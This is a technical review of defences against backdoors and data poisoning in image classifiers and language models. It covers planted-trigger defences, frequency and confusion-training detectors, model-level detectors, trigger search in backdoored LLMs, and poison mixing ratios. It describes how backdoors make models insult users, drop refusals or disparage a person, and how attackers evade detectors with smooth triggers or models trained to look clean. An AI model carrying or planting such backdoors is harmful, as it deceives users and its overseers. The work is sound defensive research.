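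Taken literally, the formula provides little training signal at the start. A long answer's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so it is tiny, whereas planting has made the random words likely. Even if the ratio rises from $10^{-20}$ to $10^{-10}$, the loss barely changes. Related training methods avoid this by using the logarithm of the ratio, and the experiments may have done so too.

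This step needs 128 clean examples, which Kim and Lee considered few enough for a person to check. They took the examples from Alpaca, the public collection of 52,000 instructions and answers that they also used for the main training. Combining each example with each of the four triggers gives 512 pairs. They trained on about four fifths of the data and used the rest to choose the best version of the model.

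### Results

Lin and colleagues tested Locphylax on a sentiment task with three attack triggers: the word "cf", the phrase "Current year 2024" and several lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 88–100% of the time. The table shows the average success rate over the three triggers. Fine-mixing, an existing defence, replaces some of the model's weights with those of a clean pretrained model and then fine-tunes the result on clean data.

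| Model | Fine-tuning on clean data | Fine-mixing | PDB | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.5% | 18.7% | 39.9% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.3% | 27.5% | 18.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.6% | 9.4% | 39.0% | 4.4% |

Locphylax averages 4.4% over all nine cases, with a high of 9.2%. Clean accuracy was about the same as before the defence. The large gap between Locphylax and clean fine-tuning shows that the protection doesn't come from additional clean training alone. The PDB results are weak evidence of how well it works on images, which Wei and colleagues designed it for.

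The 4.4% covers only backdoors the attacker planted through supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples with the desired answers. Lin and colleagues also tested two other ways of planting a backdoor. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the attacker rewards harmful answers to prompts that contain a trigger such as "CalatheaOrnata". In model editing, the attacker changes a few weights directly so that the model misclassifies news articles containing "tq". Locphylax reduced these attacks' success rates to between 0% and 8.25%.

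The defence worked less well when the trigger was a particular grammatical structure rather than fixed words. An attack that rewrote requests for harmful help to follow that structure still succeeded 23.1% of the time after the defence. It succeeded 41.2% of the time against a competing method, which adds defensive examples to the prompt while the model is in use. Both defensive triggers in Lin and colleagues' main example are fixed strings, which may explain why the grammatical trigger was harder to remove.

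Lin and colleagues also tested a backdoor whose malicious text comes after an opening refusal. Locphylax stopped all 26 attempts on each of two models, but with so few attempts, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 13%. Clean fine-tuning alone reduced the attack's success rate from 96.2% to 34.6% on Mistral and from 100% to 7.7% on Qwen, so this backdoor was easier to remove than the others.

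Kim and Lee tested MB-Defense on attacks that make a model either insult the user or refuse to answer. The attacker poisoned 20% of the training data, a much higher share than in most work on images. GPT-4o judged the models' answers to 218 instructions. The table gives the success rates of the insult attack on Llama2-7B.

| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on 128 clean examples | Fine-mixing | MB-Defense |
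|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "cf" | 83.5% | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| A grammatical structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
| A fixed sentence about a 3D movie | 96.3% | 91.3% | 41.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

After MB-Defense, the attack success rate was at most 0.9% in every case, or two successes in 218 attempts. The result for GPT-4o's writing style adds little, because clean fine-tuning also removed almost all of that backdoor. The other three results are stronger evidence. MB-Defense also reduced the attack success rate from 83.5% to zero when the trigger was the natural phrase "As my personal assistant,".

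When the attacker's goal was to make Llama2-7B refuse instructions, the defence cut the attack's success rate from about 87% to between 1.8% and 3.7%. The 1.8% came from a test in which Kim and Lee rewrote the instructions into the attacker's grammatical structure. A model trained only on clean data refused 33.0% of these instructions, perhaps because the rewriting had garbled them. This suggests that the defence does more than restore a clean model. It may also make the model less likely to refuse in general, which would matter for a model that should decline some requests.

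### The cost to ordinary answers

In the tests with insults, Qwen3-8B models treated with MB-Defense followed 77–81% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 90% for the model with no poison or defence. Poisoned models without the defence followed 78–85%. On average, the poison accounts for about 9 of the 12 percentage points lost and the defence for the other 3.

Fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples without defensive triggers raised the average to 85%, about 6 points above MB-Defense. Fine-mixing reached 85–88%, but it needs a clean model from another source and left the grammatical trigger working 59.6% of the time. On Llama2-7B, MB-Defense reduced the score to 51–55%, compared with 58% for the model trained on clean data.

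The choice of planted response strongly affects both how well the defence works and how well the model follows ordinary instructions. When Kim and Lee replaced the random words with ordinary sentences, such as one about a cat chasing a mouse, Llama2-7B followed only 22–35% of ordinary instructions, and the attacks that cause insults succeeded 17–80% of the time. Their explanation is that ordinary sentences share features with normal answers, so penalising the sentences also damages the model's ability to answer normally.

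Locphylax fits this explanation. Its planted reply, "What can I say", is an ordinary phrase, yet clean accuracy did not suffer. Unlike MB-Defense, Locphylax trains the model towards the normal answer without explicitly penalising the planted one. The tasks also differ, and classifying a sentence's sentiment is much easier than following varied instructions.

The number of planted triggers also matters. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, planting four triggers kept the success rate of every attack at or below 0.5%, and planting two kept it at or below 1.8%. With one planted trigger, the grammatical attack succeeded 99.1% of the time, up from 43.6% without the defence. With six, the attack using "cf" succeeded 78.9% of the time, up from 7.3%.

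Planting can therefore make an attack stronger if the removal step fails. Kim and Lee think that a model with six planted triggers learns a broad rule to respond specially to anything odd in the input, and that this makes it more sensitive to the attacker's trigger. Each additional trigger also added 1% of synthetic poison, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of triggers from the effect of the amount of poison.

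### Do old and new backdoors share a representation?

Both papers attribute the protection to an internal representation that the attacker's trigger shares with the planted ones, so disrupting it disables them all. Lin and colleagues support this with a map of hidden states for inputs with and without triggers. In the final layer, inputs with the attacker's trigger lay apart from normal inputs and, after planting, close to inputs with the planted triggers. In the middle layers, the triggers followed varied patterns.

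Lin and colleagues made the map with t-SNE, which arranges points from a space with thousands of dimensions on a flat surface. It is designed to keep each point near its closest neighbours but distorts larger distances, so the gap between two clusters on the map may not match the gap in the original space. The map can suggest that old and new triggers produce neighbouring hidden states, but it doesn't measure how similar the states are. Lin and colleagues don't report distances in the original space, which would have allowed a direct comparison between triggers.

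Even accurate distances in the final layer would be hard to interpret. The model chooses the next word from the last hidden state, so inputs that lead to the same reply should have similar states there. Once the attacker's trigger produces "What can I say", inputs containing it would probably cluster with those containing planted triggers, whatever happened in earlier layers. Lin and colleagues attribute the clustering to answer overwriting, and if so, the clustering can't explain why the overwriting occurs. An ordinary request to say "What can I say" would have been a useful comparison, because it calls for the same reply without a backdoor.

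Lin and colleagues' experiments on attention heads are more informative. An attention head controls how much the model draws on each earlier word. They made one head at a time spread its attention evenly over the earlier words and measured how far the attack success rate fell. In the Qwen model, this affected the attacker's trigger most at layer 18 before planting and at layer 4 afterwards, in line with the newly planted triggers. In a model poisoned through human feedback, disabling heads in layer 5 cut the attack's success by 97.0% before planting but by only 22.1% afterwards. For layer 7, the effect rose from 18.9% to 96.0%.

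This experiment gives better evidence than a map for the claim that the attacker's trigger works through different parts of the network after planting, because the experiment changes the model. It doesn't establish that the original link is gone. If the attacker's trigger now mostly produces the planted reply, the layers it now works through may just be the ones that produce that reply.

Kim and Lee measured the overlap between triggers directly, in Llama2-7B after planting and before removal. For an instruction $x$, they calculated how much each trigger shifts the final hidden state:

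$$\Delta_a(x)=h(x\oplus t_a)-h(x),\qquad \Delta_d(x)=h(x\oplus t_d)-h(x),$$

where $t_a$ is the attacker's trigger and $t_d$ a defensive one. They then found the two directions in which the attacker's shifts vary most and calculated how much of the defensive shift lies in the plane that these directions form:

$$r(x)=\frac{\|UU^{\top}\Delta_d(x)\|^2}{\|\Delta_d(x)\|^2}.$$

The columns of the matrix $U$ are the two directions, so $UU^{\top}\Delta_d(x)$ is the part of the defensive shift that lies in the attacker's plane. The value of $r$ is 1 if the whole shift lies in the plane and 0 if none of it does. For example, suppose a hidden state has three numbers, the attacker's shifts vary in the first and third, and the defensive shift is $(3,4,0)$. Then $r$ is $9/25=0.36$.

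Kim and Lee also measured the overlap in the other direction and averaged the two. The average was 0.25 for insulting answers and 0.37 for refusals, compared with 0.001 or less for randomly chosen planes. However, random planes are a very low standard for comparison. Hidden states in a language model have thousands of dimensions but don't vary equally in all of them, so two unrelated changes to an instruction can easily shift the state in similar directions.

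To test for this, Kim and Lee compared the defensive triggers with harmless changes to the instruction. For attacks that insert text, they replaced the attacker's trigger with other text. For attacks that rewrite the instruction, they used an ordinary paraphrase. The table shows how much of each shift lies in the attacker's plane.

| Attacker's trigger | Harmless change | Insults: defensive trigger | Insults: harmless change | Refusals: defensive trigger | Refusals: harmless change |
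|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | "zxfv" | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Fixed sentence | "David loves soccer." | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Grammatical structure | Paraphrase | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o's style | Paraphrase | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

When the attacker inserts a trigger, the defensive triggers overlap with it about as much as harmless text does, slightly less in the tests with insults and slightly more in those with refusals. The overlap therefore gives no clear sign of a representation specific to backdoors in these cases, even though MB-Defense stopped both attacks. When the attacker rewrites the instruction, the defensive triggers overlap with the attack more than a paraphrase does. So Kim and Lee treat these comparisons as support for their explanation mainly in attacks that rewrite the input.

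The control has two weaknesses. First, the string "zxfv" looks much like "mn" or "bb", so it may have activated the planted backdoors, in which case its high overlap would not count against the explanation. Second, a paraphrase is a natural sentence and a defensive trigger is a meaningless string, so the defensive triggers may overlap more with rewritten instructions because both are unusual inputs for the model. Inserting "zxfv" in those tests too would have helped to separate the effect of a planted trigger from the effect of any odd text.

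Kim and Lee measured the overlap only after planting, so it is unclear whether planting brought the triggers closer together. Measuring the same shifts in a model with only the attacker's poison would show whether the overlap was already there.

The model's answers provide more direct evidence that the triggers interact. Before removal, in a Qwen3-8B model with both kinds of poison, every defensive trigger sometimes caused the attacker's refusals, and the attacker's trigger occasionally produced the defender's random words. The training data contained no examples of these combinations. However, this mixing between the backdoors could also come from the broad rule about odd inputs that Kim and Lee suspect in the model with six triggers.

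Attention measurements suggest that the defended model still registers the attacker's trigger. In Llama2-7B, average attention to the trigger "cf" fell from 0.37 to 0.28, while the success rate of the refusal attack fell from 87.6% to 1.8%. Attention fell by only about a quarter, which seems too little to explain why the attack almost stopped working, so the defence may mainly change how the model responds to the trigger.

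Neither paper runs the removal step without planting triggers first, so neither isolates the effect of planting. A model trained to answer normally despite several strange strings might learn to ignore strange strings in general, even if it had no planted backdoor. MB-Defense offers indirect evidence that planting matters, because some attacks survived when Kim and Lee planted each trigger in only 0.1% of the data. A direct test would train a model with no planted backdoor on the same triggered inputs, paired with the same clean answers.

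Other research makes a shared representation more plausible. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) report that many backdoors use common internal features. Suppressing these features made attacks less successful, and amplifying them produced the attacker's behaviour without a trigger. This is stronger evidence than clusters on a map because it shows the features affect the model's output. But sharing can be partial. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that removing one backdoor suppressed another only when removing either one changed the model's activations in much the same way.

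## Can a detector be trained on synthetic poisoned samples?

A detector trained on synthetic poison can recognise attacks that were not in its training data if they leave the same kind of trace as the synthetic ones. Some detectors judge single training samples or inputs, and others judge a whole model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) compare these approaches in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. Checking a training set can't reveal a backdoor that an attacker wrote directly into a model's weights. Checking inputs can reveal one, but the defender has to run the check every time someone uses the model. Checking a whole model is needed only once, before deployment, but it doesn't identify which samples were poisoned.

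### Recognising triggers by their frequencies

*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector that examines one image at a time. It uses the image's frequency spectrum, which describes how quickly pixel values change from place to place. A clear sky has mostly low frequencies, while sharp edges and fine grain add high ones.

The discrete cosine transform computes this spectrum by writing the image as a sum of wave patterns. For an image of $N_1$ by $N_2$ pixels with values $g_{x,y}$, it gives

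$$D_{k_x,k_y}=w(k_x)\,w(k_y)\sum_{x=0}^{N_1-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N_2-1} g_{x,y}\cos\left[\frac{\pi}{N_1}\left(x+\tfrac12\right)k_x\right]\cos\left[\frac{\pi}{N_2}\left(y+\tfrac12\right)k_y\right].$$

$D_{k_x,k_y}$ is the strength of the pattern with $k_x$ half-waves in one direction and $k_y$ in the other, and the factors $w$ only set the scale. A made-up row of four pixels shows how a trigger changes the spectrum, with the scaling left out. The second row is the same except that its last pixel is white.

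| Pixel values | $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 110, 120, 130 | 460 | −32 | 0 | −2 |
| 100, 110, 120, 255 | 585 | −147 | 88 | −50 |

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so low frequencies dominate. Zeng and colleagues found strong high frequencies in every existing trigger they examined. A patch has sharp edges, and blending in an unrelated picture makes neighbouring pixels less alike. Faint noise consists of high frequencies. Even a smile generated by a neural network contains high-frequency traces of how the network enlarges images.

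The defender can therefore imitate the trace without knowing the trigger. Zeng and colleagues altered clean images by adding a white or coloured rectangle, random noise, a randomly shaped shadow or a faint copy of another image. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the spectra of clean and altered images. For CIFAR-10, they used 50,000 images of each kind and a small network with six convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. For face photographs 224 pixels wide, a single linear layer was enough.

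The table gives the share of triggered images that the detector caught. None of these triggers appeared in its training data. The middle column comes from a detector that received the pixels instead of the spectrum.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, spectrum | CIFAR-10, pixels | German traffic signs, spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square (BadNets) | 90.5% | 1.4% | 92.6% |
| Watermark | 99.99% | 72.2% | 100% |
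| Square patch computed from a model | 99.8% | 12.6% | 99.9% |
| Picture of an everyday object | 99.6% | 10.2% | 95.0% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 96.3% | 30.9% | 99.4% |
| Faint noise | 99.99% | 56.5% | 100% |
| A few altered pixels | 100% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The large gap between the two CIFAR-10 columns shows how much the transform contributes. The detector recognised new patterns, but most were made by methods also used in its training images. Those images included white rectangles and faint overlays, while BadNets uses a white square and the Hello Kitty attack uses a faint overlay.

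Zeng and colleagues don't list false alarms, but the rates can be calculated from the reported accuracy because half of each test set was clean. The detector wrongly flagged about 2.3% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and about 12% on the traffic signs. When they applied the CIFAR-10 detector to the traffic signs, it still caught almost every trigger but also flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Fine-tuning on 100 clean signs and 100 altered versions reduced false alarms to about 17%, but it also reduced detection of the Hello Kitty trigger from 96.2% to 45.7%.

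### Triggers without high frequencies

An attacker who knows about the detector can keep high frequencies out of the trigger, as Huynh and colleagues later did in *COMBAT*. Blurring an ordinary pattern is a poor way to do this. In CIFAR-10 tests by Zeng and colleagues, attacks with blurred triggers succeeded only 75.5% of the time on average, and clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 76.3%.

The better method builds the trigger step by step. At each step, the attacker calculates a small change that would push a trained network towards the target class, filters out the change's high frequencies and adds the rest to the trigger. At a 10% poison rate, the smooth trigger succeeded 97.3% of the time and left clean accuracy at 84.5%.

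On the traffic signs, the original detector caught 55.3% of images with a smooth trigger. Rejecting those images reduced the attack success rate from 97.9% to 41.0%. After Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the detector on images with the smooth trigger, it caught 85.5% of such images, and the attack success rate fell to 13.3%.

A defender usually won't have the attacker's trigger to train on, so the CIFAR-10 results for other smooth triggers are more informative. After fine-tuning on one blurred pattern, the detector recognised that pattern with 95.7% accuracy but failed on other blurred patterns and on the optimised trigger. When fine-tuned on the optimised trigger instead, it caught an average of 89.4% of images with blurred triggers it hadn't trained on.

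Zeng and colleagues explain this by how close triggered images lie to clean ones in the detector's internal representation. Images with the optimised trigger lay closest, so a boundary that separates them from clean images tends to put images with more obvious triggers on the correct side too. A defender should therefore imitate the least conspicuous attack available. The experiment doesn't test whether the detector would catch an equally inconspicuous trigger designed by someone else.

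### How often is a flag right?

Because poison is rare, a detector with a high detection rate can still flag more clean samples than poisoned ones. For example, if 1% of a 50,000-sample training set is poisoned, a detector that catches 98% of poison and wrongly flags 5% of clean samples would flag 490 poisoned samples and 2,475 clean ones.

| | In the dataset | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
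| Poisoned | 500 | 490 | 10 |
| Clean | 49,500 | 2,475 | 47,025 |

Only 490 of the 2,965 flagged samples are poisoned, or about one in six. In general, for a poison rate $p$, detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $a$, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{dp}{dp+a(1-p)}.$$

If half the samples were poisoned, as in the tests of the frequency detector, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. If 1% of the samples were poisoned and the false alarm rate were 12%, as it was on the traffic signs, about one flag in thirteen would be correct.

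How much this matters depends on what the defender does with the flagged samples. Discarding them all loses 5% of the clean data, which is usually acceptable with a large dataset. Checking them by hand takes far more effort, and with clean-label poison the checker may see nothing wrong with the samples that are poisoned. The number of flags is also weak evidence of an attack, since this detector would flag about 2,500 samples in a dataset with no poison.

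### Confusing a model to expose the poison

A defender can also look for poisoned samples without imitating a trigger. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) does this with confusion training, which disrupts what the model has learned about ordinary images, so that little except the backdoor remains.

The defender needs a small set of images known to contain no triggers, 2,000 in the main CIFAR-10 tests. Training starts from a model that has already learned from the suspect dataset, backdoor included. Each further step combines a batch of suspect images with a batch of clean images that carry random wrong labels, and minimises

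$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\mathcal{L}(F(x,\theta),y)+(\lambda-1)\,\mathcal{L}(F(x',\theta),y^{*})\right].$$

Here $x$ is a suspect image with its given label $y$, and $x'$ is a clean image with a wrong label $y^{*}$. The factor $\lambda$ is greater than 2, so the wrong labels count for more than the suspect data.

Suppose the attacker has put a checkerboard on pictures of frogs and labelled them "airplane". Training on the mislabelled clean images stops the model from using a frog's shape and colour to predict its label. These images contain no checkerboards, so they don't weaken the association between the checkerboard and "airplane". After training, the model still predicts "airplane" for the poisoned frogs, but it no longer predicts "frog" for ordinary ones. The defender flags every sample whose given label matches the model's prediction.

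Two details keep false alarms low. First, the wrong labels change at every step. If they stayed fixed, the model could memorise the clean images and still fit everything else. Second, the wrong labels never include the true one. A model guessing at random among ten classes would match the given label 10% of the time, and training it away from the true label lowers that rate.

Qi and colleagues repeat the process several times, each time leaving out the suspect samples that the model fits worst. Most of the samples left out are clean, so poison makes up a growing share of the rest. They also search for the attacker's likely target class and flag samples only in that class. The backdoored model can label the clean images, so a person doesn't need to.

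They compared the method with the frequency detector on CIFAR-10. The "attack left" columns give the attack success rate after the defender removes the flagged samples and trains a new model.

| Attack | Frequency: poison caught | Frequency: attack left | Confusion training: poison caught | Confusion training: attack left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 0.7% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blended picture | 90.7% | 33.7% | 100% | 1.6% |
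| Clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues | 100% | 1.5% | 100% | 0.9% |
| SIG, a clean-label wave pattern | 41.0% | 67.3% | 100% | 0.1% |
| WaNet, a slight warping of the image | 6.1% | 86.3% | 96.5% | 1.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 65.3% | 98.5% | 96.0% | 1.4% |

The frequency detector did worst on WaNet and SIG. WaNet's gentle warp and SIG's broad wave add few sharp edges, which fits the explanation that the detector catches other triggers by the sharp edges they add. Correct labels did not in themselves make poisons harder to detect, since the detector caught every poisoned sample from Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack.

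Catching most of the poison may not stop an attack. The frequency detector removed 90.7% of the blended images, but the backdoor still worked a third of the time. In Adap-Patch, the attacker leaves some triggered images labelled as classes other than the target, which makes the trigger less prominent inside the model. Removing two thirds of that poison hardly weakened the attack.

The developers of confusion training ran these comparisons. They also measured a false alarm rate of 34–41% for the frequency detector on the traffic signs, whereas its original results imply 12%. Confusion training wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of clean samples across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 9 on the traffic signs.

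That low rate depends on having enough clean images. With 250 instead of 2,000, false alarms rose as high as 21.4%, and detection of Adap-Patch fell to 84.3%. The new models still reached about 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so losing a fifth of the data did little harm there. The choice of network was a bigger problem, because confusion training worked reliably with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which are harder to train.

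### Detectors that judge a whole model

To train a model-level detector, the defender uses entire models as training examples. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models, called shadow models, and then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The shadow models can be quite inaccurate. For CIFAR-10, the defender had only 2% of the training data, and the clean shadow models reached 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the models being checked.

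The backdoors have to vary, because the defender doesn't know what the attacker chose. Xu and colleagues drew each trigger at random from the formula

$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\left[(1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha x\right].$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for the pixels the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, $t$ is the trigger's pattern, and $\alpha$ is its transparency. With $\alpha=0.9$, a trigger value of 200 changes a pixel from 100 to 110. With $\alpha=0$, the trigger value replaces the pixel's value.

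For images, about a fifth of the triggers covered the whole picture, with a transparency of 0.8 to 0.95. The others were squares of 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels at random positions, either opaque or at least half transparent. The pattern and target class were also random, and the poison rate ranged from 5% to 50%.

A classifier can't easily take in a whole network, so Xu and colleagues describe each one by its answers to ten test inputs. For a network with ten classes, this gives a list of 100 numbers. Most inputs would be uninformative, because a backdoored model behaves normally almost everywhere. The defender therefore adjusts the inputs and the classifier together:

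$$\min_{q_1,\dots,q_{10},\,\phi}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\left(C_\phi\left(F_i(q_1),\dots,F_i(q_{10})\right),\,b_i\right).$$

Here $F_i$ is a shadow model, $b_i$ records whether it has a backdoor, $q_1$ to $q_{10}$ are the test inputs, and $C_\phi$ is the classifier with parameters $\phi$. To check a suspect model, the defender needs only its outputs on these ten inputs. In a test on handwritten digits, training all the shadow models and the classifier took about 14 hours on one graphics card, and each check took less than 3 milliseconds.

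The results use AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, where only the attacks in the first two rows resemble the synthetic backdoors.

| Attack on the suspect models | AUC |
|---|---|
| Small patch | 92.0% |
| Blended pattern | 95.5% |
| Larger shapes, such as a heart or an apple | 89.4–97.6% |
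| Trigger that moves every class up by one | 98.6% |
| Backdoor added to a finished model by retraining it | 98.9% |
| Backdoor that stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the model | 92.8% |

The detector caught unfamiliar attacks about as well as familiar ones. Much of this performance came from training on synthetic backdoors. When Xu and colleagues trained the detector only on clean models and had it flag anything unusual, the AUC for small patches fell from 92.0% to 64.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.8% to 61.6% on handwritten digits. On records of household and business electricity use, the detector trained only on clean models did almost as well as the one trained with synthetic backdoors.

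A change of architecture may hurt detection more than a change of trigger. On models trained to tell dogs from cats, the detector's AUC ranged from 81% to 90% when it had to judge an architecture missing from its shadow models. Part of the drop may be because this test used only 64 shadow models per architecture and a harder set of images.

In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) developed a very similar detector with a narrower choice of triggers. They made 20 small patches, using ten to backdoor the training models and the other ten for testing. With about 2,000 networks per dataset, half of them backdoored in most cases, the AUC was close to 100% on CIFAR-10 and 90–96% on traffic signs. With random noise in place of the optimised test inputs, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was 59%, so optimising them was essential.

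Kolouri and colleagues think each optimised input becomes a collage of many triggers, to which a backdoored network is likely to react. That would explain why new patches of the same size were easy to detect. Patches of a different size were harder. A detector trained on 7 by 7 pixel patches scored 83% on 5 by 5 patches, and one trained on the smaller size scored 80% on the larger. Xu and colleagues sampled more broadly, which may be why their detector worked on large new shapes, although the two groups tested on different images.

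Broad sampling can still miss some triggers. When Zeng and colleagues tested Xu and colleagues' detector on models backdoored with a smooth trigger, its AUC was 7.8%, far below 50%, which means it generally rated backdoored models as cleaner than clean ones. Adding smooth triggers to the shadow models raised the AUC to 69.4%, which is still weak. The case study was small, but the detector has the same blind spot as the frequency detector, since random patches and noise all contain high frequencies.

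An attacker who has the detector can also train a backdoored model to pass as clean. Both groups found that this defeats their basic method. Xu and colleagues respond by giving the classifier new random parameters for each round of checks and adjusting only the test inputs, so the attacker can't know the parameters in advance. When attackers adapted to this version, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 94.8% for patches and 75.6% for blended patterns.

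### Detection in language models

Xu and colleagues ran one test on text, in which the suspect models judged whether film reviews were positive and the triggers were one or two random words. The detector's AUC was 89.2%, the lowest of their nine main results. Extending the approach to large language models would take a lot of compute, because the defender needs many example models and each takes far longer to train than the 12 seconds needed for a digit classifier.

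The collection in *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) could help. It contains roughly 800 backdoored language models of between 1 and 70 billion parameters, along with clean counterparts. When a trigger is present, the models stop refusing harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe or turn negative in tone. One group of models speaks badly of a particular person whenever that person is mentioned.

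Hughes and colleagues used the collection to test whether a defender can find the trigger, not to train a detector. Their defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison.

The most successful method was a simple search that inserted about 24,000 random tokens (words or pieces of words), one at a time, into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. These figures are optimistic because Hughes and colleagues included the true trigger among the candidates and tried each candidate in the position the attacker had used. A real defender would have to guess the trigger, which is much harder if it's a whole phrase.

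Methods that build a trigger from the model's gradients never found the planted one. They produced jailbreaks instead, strings that get a model to misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. Jailbreaks also interfered with the simple search. In one Qwen3-4B model that sorted prompts into safe and unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed the answer, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen3-4B model, trained to stop refusing, the trigger ranked 345th.

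To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how much each string reduced the influence of the model's weights on its tendency to refuse or, for other attacks, on the equivalent behaviour. Planted triggers usually reduced it more than jailbreaks did. Filtering on this measure removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the plots show only one average per model size, so they don't show how often the filter would discard an individual trigger.

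Backdoored models also scored up to 10% differently from matching clean models on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders watch for such shifts, but the defender in their scenario doesn't have a matching clean model to compare against.

A token search cannot find some backdoors because no specific word is needed to trigger them. The models that disparage a particular person, for example, respond to the subject of the conversation. Backdoors triggered by meaning can also respond to related subjects. A Llama-3.1-8B model with a backdoor tied to phrases for Joe Biden responded to mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama up to 97% of the time. This gives a defender more chances to notice the backdoor, but the search then identifies a type of trigger rather than the attacker's phrases.

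## How much synthetic poison should be mixed in?

No single mixing ratio suits every defence. Published ratios range from less than 1% to 75%, but they measure different things. The right amount depends mainly on what the model has to learn from the synthetic poison, and much less on how much of the data the attacker has altered.

### What the percentages measure

The table shows the usual settings for the methods that report a ratio, next to the poison rate in the same experiments.

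| Method | What the ratio measures | Mixing ratio | Attacker's poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison crafted during training (Geiping and colleagues) | Share of each batch that becomes synthetic poison | 75% | 1% in most tests |
| NAB | Share of the dataset that the defender treats as suspicious | 5% | 10% |
| PDB | Stamped clean images, relative to the size of the training set | 10% | 5% |
| P2P | Share of the dataset that the defender stamps | 20–30% | 2%, or 5% for SynAttack |
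| MB-Defense, planting | Share of the dataset that the defender replaces with triggered examples | 4% | 20% |
| MB-Defense, removal | Clean examples used to unlearn the planted triggers, relative to the size of the dataset | 0.25% | 20% |

The 75% in the first row applies to each batch. Because the defender crafts new poison for every batch, each CIFAR-10 image becomes synthetic poison about 30 times over 40 passes through the data, usually with different changes. This produces about 1.5 million synthetic poisons, compared with the attacker's 500 altered images. The 4% in MB-Defense is a fixed set of examples, each used three times in training.

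The proportion of stamped samples in the stamping methods also depends on how they are counted. PDB uses each stamped image five times per pass, so the network trains on 25,000 stamped images for every 50,000 untrusted ones. P2P adds stamped copies to the original dataset, so copies of 20–30% of the samples make up 17–23% of the enlarged dataset.

The 0.25% in the last row corresponds to the 128 clean examples that MB-Defense needs for its removal step.

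### Three ratios compared

Geiping and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of mixing ratios, testing three values of the batch share $s$. They again used Bullseye Polytope, with a poison rate of 1% on CIFAR-10 and a victim who retrained only the last layer of a network. They measured each success rate over 20 trials.

| Mixing ratio $s$ | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Training time |
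|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 92.0% | 8 minutes |
| 0.25 | 90% | 91.2% | 31 minutes |
| 0.5 | 70% | 89.8% | 35 minutes |
| 0.75 | 10% | 88.6% | 40 minutes |

Most of the protection comes from raising the poisoned share of each batch from half to three quarters. Poisoning half of each batch lowers the attack success rate by 30 points and accuracy by 2.1 points. Going to three quarters lowers the success rate by another 60 points and accuracy by only another 1.2. The difference between success rates of 90% and 70% is 18 successes against 14, which could be chance, but the fall to two successes is much too large to be chance.

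A small amount of synthetic poison therefore adds a lot of training time for little protection against this attack. At $s = 0.25$, training takes almost four times as long as usual and the attack still succeeds 90% of the time. Adding random noise to the images gave the same attack success rate with hardly any extra training time.

One likely reason is that $s$ also controls the strength of the defender's simulated attack. In a batch of 128 images, $s = 0.25$ gives about 32 poison images and 96 targets, so each poison image must influence three targets. At $s = 0.75$ there are three poison images for every target, so the model trains against a much stronger attack. Geiping and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the ratio can also be too high, because at $s = 1$ the model has no targets left to learn to classify correctly. The best value could still be somewhat above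 0.75, the highest they compared.

A lower ratio, $s = 0.5$, was enough to stop gradient matching in Yang and colleagues' tests on Tiny ImageNet. They trained their networks from scratch, which gives the defence more control over the features than retraining one layer does. The images and the attack also differed, so the two results don't show which difference made the lower ratio sufficient.

### The cost in training time

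The mixing ratio has a modest effect on training time. Tripling $s$ from 0.25 to 0.75 lengthened training by 30%. The choice of surrogate attack affects it far more. When the victim fine-tuned every layer, training took 17 minutes without a defence, 60 minutes with Bullseye Polytope as the surrogate and 4 hours 20 minutes with gradient matching. For a network trained from scratch, gradient matching increased the time about 16-fold, from 16 minutes to 4 hours 14 minutes.

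The increase in training time varies, however. In the tests on MetaPoison datasets, which left out the usual random crops and flips, training with gradient matching took about 2.5 times as long as undefended training.

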